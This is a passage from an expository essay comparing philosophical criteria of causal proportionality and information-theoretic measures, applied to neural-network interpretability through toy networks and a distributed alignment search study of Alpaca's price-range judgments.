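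Chalupka wrote in 2017 that the method still lacked compelling applications in science or industry. Two research groups at Caltech have since worked with the Schmidt Academy to turn it into an open-source Python package. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the method to data that mix discrete and continuous quantities. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) describes a more general method for compressing a variable while preserving its control over an effect. When the compressed variable must preserve all of that control with as few values as possible, this method produces the same variable as causal feature learning.

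In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson object to grouping states only by their effects. They argue that the method sometimes keeps distinctions with no practical use and sometimes erases ones that someone has reason to keep. Their version takes the user's goals into account, much as Kinney and Lombrozo would for causal claims.

### Two ways to lower total cholesterol

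Causal feature learning also excludes variables that no one can set in a well-defined way. Chalupka's example is total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a risk factor for heart disease. It is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which in the simplified example prevents it. Two diets could each lower a patient's total from 240 to 200, one by cutting LDL and the other by cutting HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart, so the instruction "reduce total cholesterol to 200" is ambiguous.

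An intervention on total cholesterol is ambiguous. Woodward's stricter condition for causation, (M\*\*), ruled out "make the target not scarlet" for the same reason. In causal feature learning, all the detailed states in a group must have the same effect, so total cholesterol does not qualify as a cause.

Another solution is to specify how the intervention happens. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) proposes drawing the detailed state at random, with each state as likely as it naturally is given the chosen coarse value. The effect of setting total cholesterol to 200 is then well defined, but it can differ between populations with different proportions of LDL and HDL.

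Averaging can also hide an influence. In an example by Shapiro and Sober, a coarse state has two equally likely realizers. One gives the effect a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9, so the average is 0.6. If the alternative coarse state also gives the effect a probability of 0.6, switching between the two coarse states makes no difference on average, even though the choice of realizer matters a great deal.

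A compromise is to allow some ambiguity and measure how much harm it does. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that one intervention on a coarse variable may correspond to many detailed interventions, and examines measures of how far a coarse model departs from the detailed model it is meant to summarize.

### The coarsest variable with determinate effects

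*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (Fang and Zhang, 2024) defines proportionality using the requirement that effects be unambiguous. It treats the effect of setting C to c as a set of probability distributions, one for each detailed state in which C has that value. The effect is determinate if these distributions are all the same. Setting Sophie's target to red has a determinate effect, unlike setting it to "not scarlet".

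One variable refines another if each of its values is a more specific way of having some value of the other, and no value of the other is left out. Their definition is then:

C is a proportional cause variable for E if C has determinate effects on E and no coarser version of C does.

Determinacy keeps the variable from being too general, and the preference for coarser versions keeps it from being too specific. The authors argue that determinacy is the probabilistic version of Yablo's requirement that a cause be enough for its effect.

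The original method has a limitation that this definition removes. It considers only variables that divide up the same set of possibilities, so it can't compare red or not red with Franklin-Hall's variable, scarlet or cyan, which covers only two colours. Under the new definition, scarlet or cyan refines red or not red, because scarlet is a way of being red and cyan is a way of not being red. Both variables have determinate effects, so the finer one is not proportional. (Scarlet or crimson would not count as a refinement, because it includes no way of not being red.)

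Fang and Zhang also give a reason to prefer the coarser variable. They prove that if a variable is a difference-maker with determinate effects, so is every refinement of it. "Whether the target is red causes pecking" therefore implies the corresponding claim about scarlet and cyan but is not implied by it, so the claim about red is more informative.

Woodward's (P*) also ranks red or not red above scarlet or cyan, because a claim about those two colours leaves out the others. But Fang and Zhang's argument favours red or not red even over a complete list of shades, which (P*) treats as equally good. This further preference holds only for bare claims that one variable causes another. A list of shades together with the rule for which ones the pigeon pecks contains all the information in the claim about red, and Fang and Zhang accept that a more complex and detailed explanation can include useful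 information about mechanisms.

They also accept a consequence that Franklin-Hall considered absurd. If the possibilities include tickling Sophie, "a red target or a tickle" is coarser than "a red target" and still has determinate effects, so it is the more proportional variable. This consequence is harder to accept in a neural network.

### Grouping activation vectors by output

In a network, the requirement is to group together all the activation vectors that produce the same probability distribution over outputs. In the stop-sign classifier, the middle layer is the later layers' only input, so a vector has the same effect whether a photograph produces it or a researcher patches it in, and the observational and causal partitions of these vectors coincide. In many other networks, some connections bypass a layer, and the information they carry can act like the hidden event behind the vertical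 bars. The researcher therefore has to patch each vector into many different inputs and compare the average results.

Exact grouping may not simplify anything. If a network gives a probability to each of thousands of words, hardly any two vectors will produce identical distributions, so almost every vector will be in its own class. If small differences are allowed, the groups depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.51 and 0.51 matches 0.52, but 0.50 does not match 0.52. Chalupka notes that the definitions still work for continuous variables such as temperature, but nobody had extended the theorem to them.

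A coarser description of the output avoids this, but the researcher must then justify that description. *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question* (Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang, 2024) argues that existing accounts of proportionality leave open how detailed the effect should be, and develops a counterpart to proportionality for that choice.

If the output is just the label, the classifier's vectors fall into two classes, depending on whether the octagon sum exceeds 2. But the same variable can also be described as "whether the later layers will output 'stop sign'". The grouping procedure doesn't distinguish between these descriptions, because it defines the values of the cause by the probabilities of the effect.

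Every layer of every network has such a variable, even if nobody understands the layer. The variable has determinate effects, no coarser variable does, and it satisfies Woodward's conditional irrelevance. But it explains nothing to say that the network output "stop sign" because its activations were of the kind that lead to "stop sign". Moving to an earlier layer does not help, because a researcher can also group that layer's vectors, or even the photographs, by the label they produce.

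Chalupka and colleagues assume that the behaviour comes after the image and is "in no way represented in the image". This assumption rules out the behaviour being its own cause, but it still allows a variable whose only description refers to the behaviour.

Suppose that the classifier also outputs "stop sign" whenever unit 300, which responds to white lettering, exceeds 6. Here are three possible states of the middle layer:

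| Octagon sum | Unit 300 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Stop sign |
| 0 | 8 | Stop sign |
| 1.5 | 4 | Another label |

The procedure puts the first two states in one class, although one produces the label through the octagon and the other through the lettering. The same problem arose with the red target and the tickle. The variable is proportional by Fang and Zhang's definition, but it does not distinguish the two routes to the label.

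One safeguard is to require a description of the variable in terms of the activations alone, in a form chosen beforehand, such as a weighted sum with a single cut-off. In the original classifier, the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the cut-off 2 describe the variable. With unit 300 added, no such description exists. The third state in the table is exactly halfway between the other two, so any weighted sum that exceeds a cut-off in both of them must also exceed it in the third. The failed search alerts the researcher to the second route. Without a limit on the form, a copy of the later layers would count as a description, and the variable would again restate the output.

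The description should also correspond to something that people can identify in the photograph without knowing the label. If the sum is high for red octagons in general, including an octagonal balloon, the claim that the network detected an octagon has passed a test it could have failed. Interventions inside the network can't establish this correspondence on their own. *QCC-WM* (2026), which constructs coarse variables inside a model that predicts how visual scenes change, similarly warns that interventions within the model do not guarantee that its variables are the ones at work in the world.

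Another check is whether the variable explains an effect the researcher did not use to construct it. The octagon sum explains the classifier's confidence as well as its label, while the yes-or-no summary explains only the label. But failing this check doesn't make a variable useless. Chalupka regards coarse variables as specific to a task, since an insect may need to group what it sees by brightness and motion, while a person would group it by faces and objects.

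A description in terms of activations also lets a researcher predict the results of new edits. From the weights and the cut-off, the researcher can calculate that the smallest change that removes the label lowers unit 12 from 3 to 1.2 and unit 40 from 4 to 1.6, leaving the other 510 activations unchanged. This brings the sum down to exactly 2. "The activations lead to 'stop sign'" is true of the same vectors, but it doesn't specify which units to change.

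## The criteria calculated on a network of two units

The stop-sign classifier's middle layer has 512 activations, so it has far too many possible states to list. The criteria are easier to compare first on a cause with only a few possible states, such as the dose of a drug, and then on a network with two units.

### A drug with five doses

In List and Menzies's example, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures patients at 150 mg or more. When a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, the proportional cause is a dose of at least 150 mg, while "exactly 150 mg" is too specific and "more than 50 mg" is too general.

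The dose has five values, but this answer turns it into a yes-or-no property. List and Menzies think causation is a relation between variables, and they treat properties as the special case of two-valued variables. They also explain why "a 150 mg dose caused the recovery" can sound right. A speaker who stresses the number conveys that some other doses in the range would have failed.

"Exactly 150 mg" fails only because the doses include 200 mg. If 150 mg were the largest dose available, "exactly 150 mg" and "at least 150 mg" would describe the same patients, and both would pass.

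If the five doses are equally likely, the uncertainty about recovery is 0.97 bits. Knowing whether the dose was at least 150 mg removes all of it. Knowing whether it was more than 50 mg removes 0.42 bits, and knowing whether it was exactly 150 mg removes 0.32.

### Nine states and five candidates

In the drug example, a single quantity determines the effect, but a network usually combines several. Suppose that two units have independent activations, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and that the output fires if the activations sum to at least 3.

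| | Second unit 0 | Second unit 1 | Second unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First unit 0** | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 |
| **First unit 1** | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3, fires |
| **First unit 2** | Sum 2 | Sum 3, fires | Sum 4, fires |

On this occasion the state is (1, 2), so the output fires. The five candidate causes are the full vector, the sum, the threshold (whether the sum is at least 3), the first unit, and the exact pattern (whether the vector is (1, 2)).

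The full vector and the exact pattern describe the present state identically and differ only in their alternatives. The vector has eight other values, while the pattern has only "not (1, 2)". Yablo's test and List and Menzies's criterion apply to properties, so neither distinguishes between these two candidates.

By Yablo's test, the threshold screens off everything more specific. If the sum had been at least 3 without the vector being (1, 2), the state would have been (2, 1) or (2, 2), and the output would still have fired. The threshold also screens off a sum of exactly 3, because the only other sum that meets it is 4, which also makes the output fire. A cut-off of 2 is too general, since a sum of 2 would not have made the output fire. It is also too general to cite only the fact that the first unit was 1. If that unit had been 1 but the vector had been different, the state would have been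 (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the output would not have fired.

List and Menzies's criterion requires a choice of nearby states. If these are the states one step from (1, 2) in one unit, they are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The output fires in (2, 2), so neither the exact pattern nor a sum of exactly 3 was needed for the effect. The first unit's value of 1 fails both conditions, because the output doesn't fire in (1, 1), where the unit is still 1, and does fire in (2, 2), where the unit is 2. Treating all nine states as equally close gives the same verdicts.

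The table also includes Woodward's conditional irrelevance, which requires that nothing else in the vector matter once the candidate is fixed, and Fang and Zhang's definition, which selects the coarsest variable with determinate effects.

| Candidate | Yablo | List and Menzies | Conditional irrelevance | Fang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | Too specific | Fails (ii) | Holds trivially | Not the coarsest |
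| Sum | Too specific | Fails (ii) | Holds | Not the coarsest |
| Threshold | Passes | Meets both | Holds | Proportional |
| First unit | Too general | Fails both | Fails | Effects not determinate |
| Exact pattern | Too specific | Fails (ii) | Fails | Effects not determinate |

All five candidates meet Woodward's minimal condition for causation. With the second unit at 2, for example, lowering the first from 1 to 0 stops the output from firing. (P*) does not distinguish between the vector, the sum and the threshold, because each of them, together with a rule, fully describes when the output fires. The threshold is the only candidate that meets every criterion.

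### The same candidates in bits

The output fires in three of the nine states, so its entropy is 1/3 × log₂ 3 + 2/3 × log₂ 1.5 = 0.92 bits. The vector, the sum and the threshold each remove all of this uncertainty.

The first unit removes only part of the uncertainty about the output. When it is 0, the output never fires. When it is 1, the output fires in one case out of three, and when it is 2, in two out of three. The values 1 and 2 each leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so the average is 2/3 × 0.92 = 0.61 bits, and the first unit removes 0.92 − 0.61 = 0.31 bits.

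| Candidate | Own entropy | Information about firing | Unused detail | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 3.17 | 0.92 | 2.25 | 0.29 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Threshold | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| First unit | 1.58 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 0.14 |
| Exact pattern | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

PROP, Gebharter and Eronen's measure, agrees with the other criteria about the threshold, but its ranking lower down is harder to defend. It puts the exact pattern slightly above the first unit, although the first unit gives 50% more information about firing. The pattern scores higher only because it contains so little detail that could be irrelevant to firing.

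### From firing to a graded score

Now suppose the explanandum is a score equal to the sum minus 2.5, which ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. The output fires exactly when the score is positive. The network is unchanged, but the sum is now the proportional variable. The threshold is too coarse because the score can change while the threshold stays at "yes", as when moving from (1, 2) to (2, 2) raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5.

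| Candidate | Information about the score | PROP |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| First unit | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Exact pattern | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The threshold carries 0.92 of the score's 2.20 bits. Its PROP for the score is 0.42, the same as the sum's PROP for firing, although the threshold is too coarse for the score and the sum was too fine for firing. PROP treats cause and effect symmetrically, so a low value doesn't show whether to add detail or remove it. To find out, a researcher has to look at the two conditional entropies separately.

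The graded score is also a problem for List and Menzies's criterion. If the effect is a score of exactly 0.5, a sum of 3 meets both conditions, as it should. But the exact pattern (1, 2) also meets both if the nearby states are again those one step away in one unit. Every such step changes the sum, so no nearby state has a score of 0.5. The only other state with that score is (2, 1), which differs from (1, 2) in both units. If (2, 1) counts as nearby, the pattern is no longer a cause.

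### When most inputs leave both units at zero

So far every state has been equally likely, but a feature may be absent from most inputs. Suppose that 90% of cases are at (0, 0) and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining eight states. The output then fires in 3.75% of cases, and the information that the threshold provides about firing falls from 0.92 to 0.23 bits.

The threshold still removes all the uncertainty about the effect, though there is less of it to remove. Verdicts that depend only on how the output responds to each state, including conditional irrelevance, also stay the same. A figure in bits therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the effect's entropy.

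The new distribution also makes the two units correlated, so if one is above 0, the other usually is too. In recorded activations, the first unit now carries 0.16 bits of information about whether the output fires, or 70% of the total, compared with 33% before. If a researcher instead sets the first unit with the same frequencies but independently of the second, it carries only about 0.016 bits, because the units are then rarely active together and the output almost never fires. The recorded and experimental figures were the same when the states were equally likely.

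### Units with real values

Activations in most networks can take values other than 0, 1 and 2. If each unit is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, the sum reaches 3 in one-eighth of cases, and the vector, the sum and the threshold each carry 0.54 bits of information about firing. This information cannot exceed 1 bit, however finely the units vary, because the output is yes or no.

The information between the sum and the score is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many binary digits and the sum determines every digit of the score. The usual way to get a finite figure is binning, which divides the range into intervals and records only which interval a value falls into.

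| Width of the score's bins | Number of bins | Information from the sum (bits) | Information from the threshold (bits) | Threshold's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.75 | 0.54 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 3.73 | 0.54 | 15% |
| 0.125 | 32 | 4.72 | 0.54 | 12% |

Halving the bin width adds about one bit to the sum's information and nothing to the threshold's. The threshold omits something about the score at every width, but how much it appears to omit depends on the width chosen. The threshold's PROP equals its share here, so it also falls as the bins get narrower.

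A partial cause can still give a finite amount of information without any binning. The first unit gives 0.72 bits about the exact score, because the second unit's unknown contribution blurs the relation as noise would. The threshold gives less, 0.54 bits, although it gave more when the units had whole-number values. The output now fires less often, so learning whether it fired is less informative on average.

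Real noise makes the sum's information finite too. If the score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum gives about 3 bits. Halving the standard deviation adds about one bit, so if a researcher adds noise just to get a finite number, the amount of noise is as arbitrary as the width of a bin.

### What binned information had been measuring

These difficulties affected a well-known debate about whether networks discard information about their inputs as they learn. Researchers had binned each unit's activations to estimate the information between the input and a layer, and found that the estimate fell during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true value could not have fallen in these noise-free networks.

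If the inputs are continuous, the information is infinite. If they come from a finite dataset, almost any setting of the weights gives each input its own activation vector, so the information equals the entropy of the dataset. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the curves settled at that value. With larger bins, the curves fell as the activations for inputs of the same class clustered more tightly, because activations in the same bin count as identical.

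Their remedy was to add random noise to every hidden unit as part of the network's normal operation. On MNIST, networks with a noise level of 0.05 made 50 errors on average, as many as networks without noise. At a level of 0.5 they made 2,200. A researcher can therefore rule out noise levels that damage the network, but many lower levels remain possible, and each gives a different number of bits.

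The placement of the bins also affects the result. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a few unusually high activations, which stretch the range until most of the others fall into the first bin. It found more compression with bins that adapted to the activations than with fixed ones. The effect of bin width also grows with the number of units in a layer. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the binned entropy of a layer with d units and m bins per unit is at most d log₂ m, so halving the bin width can add as much as one bit per unit.

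### Effective information

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, used binning to measure the influence of one layer on the next. They set all of a layer's units at random, independently and with every value equally likely, and calculated the mutual information between that layer and the next. They call the result effective information:

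EI = I(L₁; L₂) given do(L₁ = Hᵐᵃˣ),

where Hᵐᵃˣ stands for the most random setting possible. This is the causal version of mutual information from the RNA example, with a fixed rule for how often to use each setting. The result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs in a dataset, which they considered an advantage for explaining how networks handle new inputs, but many of the random settings may be ones that no input would produce.

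For a single connection between two units, they tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. The number of bins changed the height of the curve relating effective information to the connection's weight, but not its shape. This supports comparing networks measured with the same bins, but it doesn't make any particular number of bits meaningful on its own.

Marrow and colleagues also split effective information into two parts. Sensitivity is the total that the connections would transmit if each operated alone, and degeneracy is what the layer loses because their effects overlap. In the two-unit network with whole-number values, each unit alone would transmit 1.58 bits about the score, so sensitivity is 3.17 bits. Effective information is 2.20 bits, so degeneracy is 0.97 bits, which is exactly the amount of detail in the vector that the score does not reflect. The division makes less sense for firing, because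 neither unit can reach 3 alone, so sensitivity is zero and degeneracy is −0.92 bits.

The method was practical only for tiny networks, so Marrow and colleagues shrank the MNIST images to 5 × 5 pixels, removed half the digits and used hidden layers of six units. Each calculation still took ten million random settings. They found that effective information changed most when the network's errors were falling fastest, and barely changed once the network had begun to overfit, that is, to keep adapting to its training examples without improving on new ones.

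*Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) avoids bins by treating a network's prediction error as random noise around the output. A more accurate network then has less noise and more effective information. But this error is a mismatch between the network and the data, not randomness in the network. If the two-unit network predicted its target perfectly, the noise would be zero and the information would be infinite again.

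### Work from 2025 and 2026

One recent approach is to study networks whose activations are discrete to begin with. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks where each unit in the measured layers was either on or off. A layer's information about the input is then finite and equals the entropy of its on-off patterns.

Estimating that entropy still takes a lot of data. With about 800 examples, the estimates were reliable for layers of up to seven units, and with 10,000 examples, for layers of up to ten. In larger layers, nearly every example has its own pattern, so whatever the network does, the estimate approaches log₂ N, where N is the number of examples. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that a layer of eight units with 8-bit activations would need about 10³⁵ examples.

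Within the reliable range, one network trained on MNIST ended with slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information in its last hidden layer. This suggests the layer had nearly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit, which would make it close to the coarsest variable that fixes the label. But less information did not generally mean higher accuracy. The rank correlation between a layer's information and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the network and the task.

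Other researchers use noise that the network already has. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly disturbs activations so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that multiplies each activation by a random number. It proves that under mild conditions this makes the information between the input and the layer finite, including for smooth activation functions that an earlier proof did not cover. This noise is less arbitrary than noise added for the measurement, at least if the network also uses it after training.

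Across about 500 networks, Adilova and colleagues found that low information about the input did not reliably indicate that a layer had grouped inputs by class. In most of their setups, layers with tighter groups had more information about the input, and in some they had less. Information can be low because the layer ignores differences within a class or because the noise is strong. In the two-unit network, enough noise would reduce the sum's information about the score to 0.54 bits, the same as the threshold's, but would not turn the sum into a yes-or-no variable.

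*InfoQ* (2025) uses information to decide how precisely to store the numbers in each part of a network. To make the estimates manageable, it compresses the inputs and replaces mutual information with sliced mutual information, which is averaged over random one-dimensional projections of the data. This can be a sensible way to compare layers, but the result is not the quantity that defines specificity and PROP.

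A third solution is to assume that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to many variables. For two quantities with correlation ρ, the information is then

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

The formula requires no bins, but it captures only linear relations. In the two-unit network with real values, the first unit's correlation with the score is 0.71, so the formula gives 0.5 bits instead of the true 0.72. If the score were the square of the sum's distance from 2, the correlation between the sum and the score would be zero, and the formula would give 0 bits even though the sum would still determine the score.

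Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, relied on this assumption to study causal emergence, the idea that a coarse description can have predictive power that its parts lack individually. Their network had 500 fixed units feeding a small trained layer, and its task was to predict the next step of a changing signal. They summarized the trained layer with three numbers, V, and calculated

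Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yₜⁱ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Yₜⁱ is the activation of unit i at time t. A positive Ψ means that the summary predicts its own next state better than the separate units do when their contributions are added up.

The subtraction counts information shared between units more than once. A similar calculation for the two-unit score gives 2.20 − 0.61 − 0.61 = 0.97 bits. Adding nine copies of the first unit to the layer, all ignored by the output, would lower the result to −4.54 bits without changing how the score depends on the sum. Rajpal and Goodman (2026) corrected for information shared by pairs of units in *Invariance before structure*, a later study with 500 units. Ψ was still negative throughout, so they interpreted only its changes. It fell early in training and then rose. When they trained the network on scrambled targets, Ψ still fell early but did not rise later, which suggests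 that the rise came from learning the task.

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) applied a related measure to agents that learn by trial and error. They first transformed each unit's activations to make them more Gaussian, but 28.53% of the units still failed a test for this. The formula also requires the units' joint distribution to be Gaussian, which would not be guaranteed even if every unit had passed. To keep the calculation manageable, they divided 64 units into two groups and averaged each group, so they chose a coarse description before measuring emergence. They found that causal emergence early in training predicted an agent's final reward better than several standard measures did.

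These measures of causal emergence are calculated from recorded activity, so they measure how well one state predicts the next. As the correlated units illustrated, this can differ greatly from what happens when someone sets a unit. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) is closer to proportionality because it compares descriptions by how sufficient and how necessary causes are at each level of detail. It suggests deep networks as a possible application. In the two-unit network, the vector is already sufficient for firing, so moving to the sum and then to the threshold could improve the cause only by making it more necessary.

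### Testing a variable without counting bits

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tested over thirty measures on ten systems for which researchers agree on a correct high-level explanation. It then tested which measures detected faults deliberately introduced into each explanation. Only measures based on interventions detected these faults reliably, and only when they also included interventions on the parts that the explanation left out. Information-based measures missed some of the faults.

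The successful kind of test is easy to run on the two units. To check whether the sum explains the score, a researcher changes the vector from (1, 2) to (2, 1) and finds that the score stays at 0.5. To check the threshold, the researcher changes the vector to (2, 2) and finds that the score rises by 1, although the threshold hasn't changed. Both results are in the units of the score, so they don't depend on bins or added noise, and real-valued activations pose no special problem. The paper's own measure averages such errors over many interventions and can stabilize after as few as 30.

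An average error still depends on which interventions the researcher samples. With real values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the sum accounts for all of the variance in the score, the first unit for 50%, and the threshold for 38%. With whole-number values, the first unit still accounts for 50%, but the threshold accounts for 67%, so their order reverses, as it did when measured in bits.

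## Yes-or-no and graded variables in Alpaca's answer about a price

We chose the rule that the two-unit network followed, but with a trained language model, researchers have to guess the rule and then test the guess. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that is no longer current, by studying how it decides whether a price lies between two others. They chose this simple task partly because public models of that size failed at most reasoning problems with intermediate steps.

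### Four ways to check a price

Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave the item's price. All amounts were below 10 dollars. The two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps. With gaps in this range, it answered correctly 85% of the time.

The researchers compared four hypotheses about what Alpaca computes along the way.

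| Hypothesis | Variable to find inside Alpaca | Rule for answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound (yes or no) | The variable is yes, and the price is below the upper bound |
| Left and Right Boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound (both yes or no) | Both variables are yes |
| Mid-point Distance | The mid-point of the two bounds (a number) | The price is no further from the mid-point than half the distance between the bounds |
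| Bracket Identity | The two bounds (a pair of numbers) | The price lies between them |

All four rules give the correct answer for every price, so Alpaca's answers alone can't show which one it follows.

### Copying part of an activation vector

Activation patching usually overwrites everything a component computes. An interchange intervention can be narrower, copying only the part of the activations that is supposed to encode one variable. It uses two prompts, called the base and the source:

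1. Choose a layer and a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Alpaca has a vector of 4,096 activations for each token at each layer.
2. Choose a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of possible vectors.
3. Run Alpaca on the source prompt and record the part of the vector that lies in the subspace.
4. Run it on the base prompt, substitute the recorded part, and let the later layers finish the computation.
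5. Make the same substitution in the hypothesized rule, and check whether Alpaca's answer matches the rule's.

If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new vector is

h′ = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source,

where I is the identity matrix.

In the stop-sign classifier, the octagon sum corresponds to a one-dimensional subspace. Suppose the sum weights unit 12 by 0.6 and unit 40 by 0.8. If the units have activations 3 and 4 for one photograph and 5 and 0 for another, the sums are 5 and 3. Copying the second photograph's sum into the run on the first changes the activations to 1.8 and 2.4. The sum is now 3, although neither unit had its new activation for either photograph.

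Researchers don't know in advance which subspace to use, so distributed alignment search finds one by training. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the subspace's directions until the substitutions produce the predicted answers as often as possible. Wu and colleagues added a way to learn the number of dimensions too. They trained the search on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others, in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at each token from the first digit of the price onwards.

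The resulting score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of substitutions after which the model's answer matches the hypothesis.

### One pair of prices

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the base price is 1.50, with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source price is 9.50, with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. The correct answer to both prompts is no.

To test Left Boundary, the researcher copies the yes-or-no value for whether the price is above the lower bound from the source run into the base run. The value is no in the base, where the price of 1.50 is below the lower bound of 2.50, and yes in the source, where 9.50 is above 3.50. The base price is already below its upper bound of 7.50, so changing Left Boundary to yes should change the answer to yes. Copying the source price instead would leave the answer at no, because 9.50 is above the base's upper bound.

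The table gives the predicted answer for each variable, and adds a second base prompt with the same bounds but a price of 8.00.

| Value copied from the source | Predicted answer, base price 1.50 | Predicted answer, base price 8.00 |
|---|---|---|
| The price is above the lower bound | Yes | No |
| The price is not below the upper bound | No | No |
| The mid-point is 6.00 | No | Yes |
| The bounds are 3.50 and 8.50 | No | Yes |

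With a base price of 1.50, only the first substitution should change the answer. The other three predictions would come true even if the substitution had no effect, so a fair test needs many pairs, including ones like the second. For the same reason, a score has to be compared with a random subspace's score.

### The scores

The last column shows each score rescaled so that 0 corresponds to the result for a random subspace and 1 corresponds to 0.85, Alpaca's accuracy on the task.

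| Hypothesis | Best score | Random subspace (approximate) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A score can exceed the task accuracy because a substitution sometimes corrects an error. The yes-or-no variables scored clearly higher than the other two, which still did better than random subspaces. The yes-or-no variables' high scores were concentrated mainly in the middle layers shortly after the price and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. The other two had middling scores almost everywhere.

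The Left Boundary result also held for new price bounds. The researchers found a subspace using bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, and it scored 0.95 when they tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. For Left and Right Boundary, the score fell only to 0.83 when they put an irrelevant sentence before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

As a further control, they applied the method to a model of the same design with random weights. Some subspaces scored up to 69%, about as well as always giving the most common answer, but the score fell to 0% in the new settings.

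### What the philosophical versions select

To compare these results with the criteria for proportionality, suppose the bounds are 1.30 and 8.55, the price is 3.50, and Alpaca answers yes by making both comparisons. Suppose also that the price is fixed and the bounds can vary.

| Candidate | Yablo | List and Menzies | Conditional irrelevance | Fang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is above the lower bound | Too general | Meets both | Fails | Effects not determinate |
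| Both comparisons | Passes | Meets both | Holds | Not the coarsest |
| The mid-point is 4.925 | Too specific | Fails (ii) | Fails | Effects not determinate |
| The bounds are 1.30 and 8.55 | Too specific | Fails (ii) | Holds trivially | Not the coarsest |

The lower-bound comparison is too general because bounds of 0.50 and 3.00 would also satisfy it, and the answer would then be no. It meets List and Menzies's conditions only because the upper bound would have to fall by more than 5 dollars to change the answer, and such cases are presumably not nearby. The mid-point is needlessly exact, yet it does not determine the answer, since bounds of 3.67 and 6.18 have the same mid-point but exclude 3.50.

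All four candidates meet Woodward's minimal condition for causation. His (P*) ranks the two comparisons and the exact bounds equally if each comes with its rule for answering. Fang and Zhang's definition selects whether the price lies between the bounds, a variable that the researchers did not test. This variable is so close to the answer itself that it would explain little about how Alpaca reaches the answer.

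Left Boundary therefore has the highest score in the experiment although its variable fails most of these criteria. A variable can score high without being proportional to the answer, because the score measures whether the variable has the role that a proposed rule gives it, and other parts of the network can carry out the rest of the rule. The philosophical criteria compare descriptions of a cause once we know what depends on what.

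The two comparisons also complicate Woodward's distinction between variables and values. They are separate variables inside the network if their subspaces can be changed independently. A researcher can copy "not above the lower bound" into a run where the price is already too high, producing a combination that no prompt would produce. In the prompts, the comparisons are not independent, because no price can be both too low and too high. There, "too low", "within the bounds" and "too high" look like three values of one variable, much like shades of a colour.

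### Not computed, or computed at a different grain

The winning and losing variables differ in more than how finely they divide the possibilities. The comparisons depend on the item's price, while the mid-point and the bounds don't. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Alpaca represents yes-or-no variables rather than graded ones. A fair test of grain would compare the yes-or-no variable "the price is above the lower bound" with its graded counterpart, the margin by which the price exceeds that bound.

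This experiment could not have distinguished the yes-or-no variable from the graded margin. In the worked pair, the source's margin is 9.50 − 3.50 = 6.00. Copying a margin of 6.00 into the base should make the answer yes, just as copying "above the lower bound" should. The same is true of every pair, because the margin affects the answer only through whether it is positive. Both hypotheses would therefore produce identical training examples, and so the same subspace and the same score. The subspaces the method found were also large enough to hold a graded quantity, since each variable used 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

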